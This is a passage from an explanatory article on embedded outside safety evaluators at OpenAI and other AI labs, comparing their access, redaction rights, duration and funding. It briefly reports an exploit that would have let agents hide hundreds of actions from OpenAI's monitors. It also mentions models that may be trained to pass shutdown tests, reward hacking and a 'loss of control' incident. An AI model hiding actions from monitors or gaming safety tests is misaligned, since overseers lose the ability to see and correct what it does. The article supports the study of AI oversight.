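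Transluce agreed to a six-week on-site pilot at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will review OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether a finished model behaves as intended, and assess how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. OpenAI must approve in advance which models, safety documents and researchers Transluce can access. Infobae adds that in 2027 Transluce plans to study how OpenAI uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which would be useful because even excellent tests don't protect anyone if the company ignores the results.

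Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and help to correct them. Goodfire says it will have "deep access" but has not defined the phrase. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz says this looks a lot like contract work. The work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but someone who helps to repair a training run is badly placed to judge whether the repair worked.

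OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Although the refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, an evaluator that a company might one day buy has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also includes protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and observing cooling-off periods. Such rules are normal in financial auditing, where a former auditor may have to wait before taking certain jobs at a client.

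### The terms side by side

| Review | Time | Main access | Who may redact | May reviewers disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Covered February and March | Internal models with raw chains of thought; information on how each company used and monitored AI | Each company approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose | Not reported |
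| METR and Redwood's pilot on OpenAI's monitoring | 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documents, the monitor's settings, interviews | OpenAI | Not independently |
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry, with a Redwood researcher | Six days over three visits | About 1,300 agent transcripts, including chains of thought | OpenAI | Yes; the report notes important ones |
| METR's study of faster AI research at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | Internal records and about 15 interviews, but no unreleased models | Anthropic | Yes, and METR could say whether its findings depended on them |
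| Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI | Four months, agreed in November | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, approved staff | OpenAI, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Yes, with an explanation of their effect |

In all five reviews, the company ultimately decided whether its confidential information could be published. The reviews differed most in how long the evaluators had, what they could examine and how openly they could describe the gaps.

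Outside evaluators are getting considerably more time. Apollo's assessment will take 24 person-months if all six researchers work full-time for four months. METR's study at Anthropic took between six and seven person-months, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks. A four-month stay also gives evaluators time to learn which records to ask for. OpenAI first invited the Hugging Face team for only two days, and the team got a fuller set of transcripts because it pointed out gaps and came back.

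The terms of METR and Redwood's pilot show that openness has not improved steadily. The terms of each new agreement seem to depend on what the evaluator can negotiate, because there is no common standard for them.

### Employee-level access or a workable start?

The November agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI says evaluators will receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. An evaluator with employee-level access would not need separate permission for each colleague, and could follow a lead from one model to another.

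Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its description of the terms relies largely on what OpenAI and the evaluators have published.

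TecnoAndroid reports that Apollo thinks a truly independent evaluation requires employee-level access, including access to any data, logs and documents that a developer might want to hide. Apollo does not claim to have this access. John Steidley of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gives the example of a model that scores well on a test of whether it lets people shut it down. Only someone who can search the training data can tell whether the developer trained the model to pass that test.

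In its defence, OpenAI says nobody has yet established how embedded evaluation should work. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, told NPR that the company expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the evaluators would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights.

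METR and Redwood's pilot supports part of this defence. Despite tight restrictions, they found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. When outsiders find such a flaw and leak nothing, the company has some reason to let them see more. Starting small also limits the damage if an evaluator turns out to be careless.

Evaluators' conclusions would remain uncertain even with fuller access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results apply outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents. Records of real internal use, which Apollo is due to examine, should help with this more than another artificial test.

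But a pilot is a first step only if more access follows. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but fears that OpenAI is quietly replacing a strong commitment with a weaker one. He notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. METR's second assessment and Transluce's work in 2027 should give early evidence of whether access is growing.

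OpenAI could relax some of its restrictions at little commercial cost. Withholding a model's architecture from evaluators protects a secret that rivals would pay for. Requiring evaluators to report every unapproved employee who contacts them protects much less, because OpenAI can already redact confidential information before publication. The rule does make employees less likely to volunteer secrets unrelated to the assessment, but OpenAI could instead limit the subjects of these conversations and let employees stay anonymous to the company.

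### Money and the next invitation

Most of these evaluators are small nonprofits that now have to examine some of the richest companies in the world. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that part of the problem is that nobody has settled who will pay for this work. Evaluators have a reason to keep the companies happy if the companies pay them, while the number of assessments funded by donors depends on how much donors give. Faculty can draw on the resources of its large parent company, Accenture, but Accenture sells AI services to businesses and may have commercial interests in the companies that Faculty assesses.

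METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It does accept free access to models and the tokens to run them. Those can be worth a lot. The computing credits for the Hugging Face inquiry were worth roughly $400,000. A donor or a government could provide the credits instead, but evaluators would still need the company's permission.

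Outside evaluators depend heavily on developers' permission. Of the 15 model evaluations METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, it describes 12 as partnerships with the developer. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR could test without asking because anyone can download their weights. If an evaluator loses the goodwill of a company whose models are closed, it can no longer examine most of what it set out to study.

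Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the thought of future invitations had influenced their Hugging Face report. They also said they had edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Feedback can make a report more accurate, and the published findings were unflattering to OpenAI. But readers can't tell how much harsher a report might have been if the evaluators had not needed another invitation.

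Longer contracts would ease this pressure. If a company had to give an evaluator access for three years, and could end the agreement early only for a proven breach of confidentiality, the evaluator could write a critical report in the first year without losing access for the next two. The company would also need protection, such as the right to replace an individual who mishandled information. An outside arbitrator could settle disputes over ending the agreement or replacing someone.

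State authorities don't need an invitation from the company. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta said the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. The state can ask a judge to order the release of internal records that a company would rather withhold. But a lawsuit can take years, and it is about whether past events broke the law. Apollo and METR are supposed to find problems while OpenAI can still change the model.
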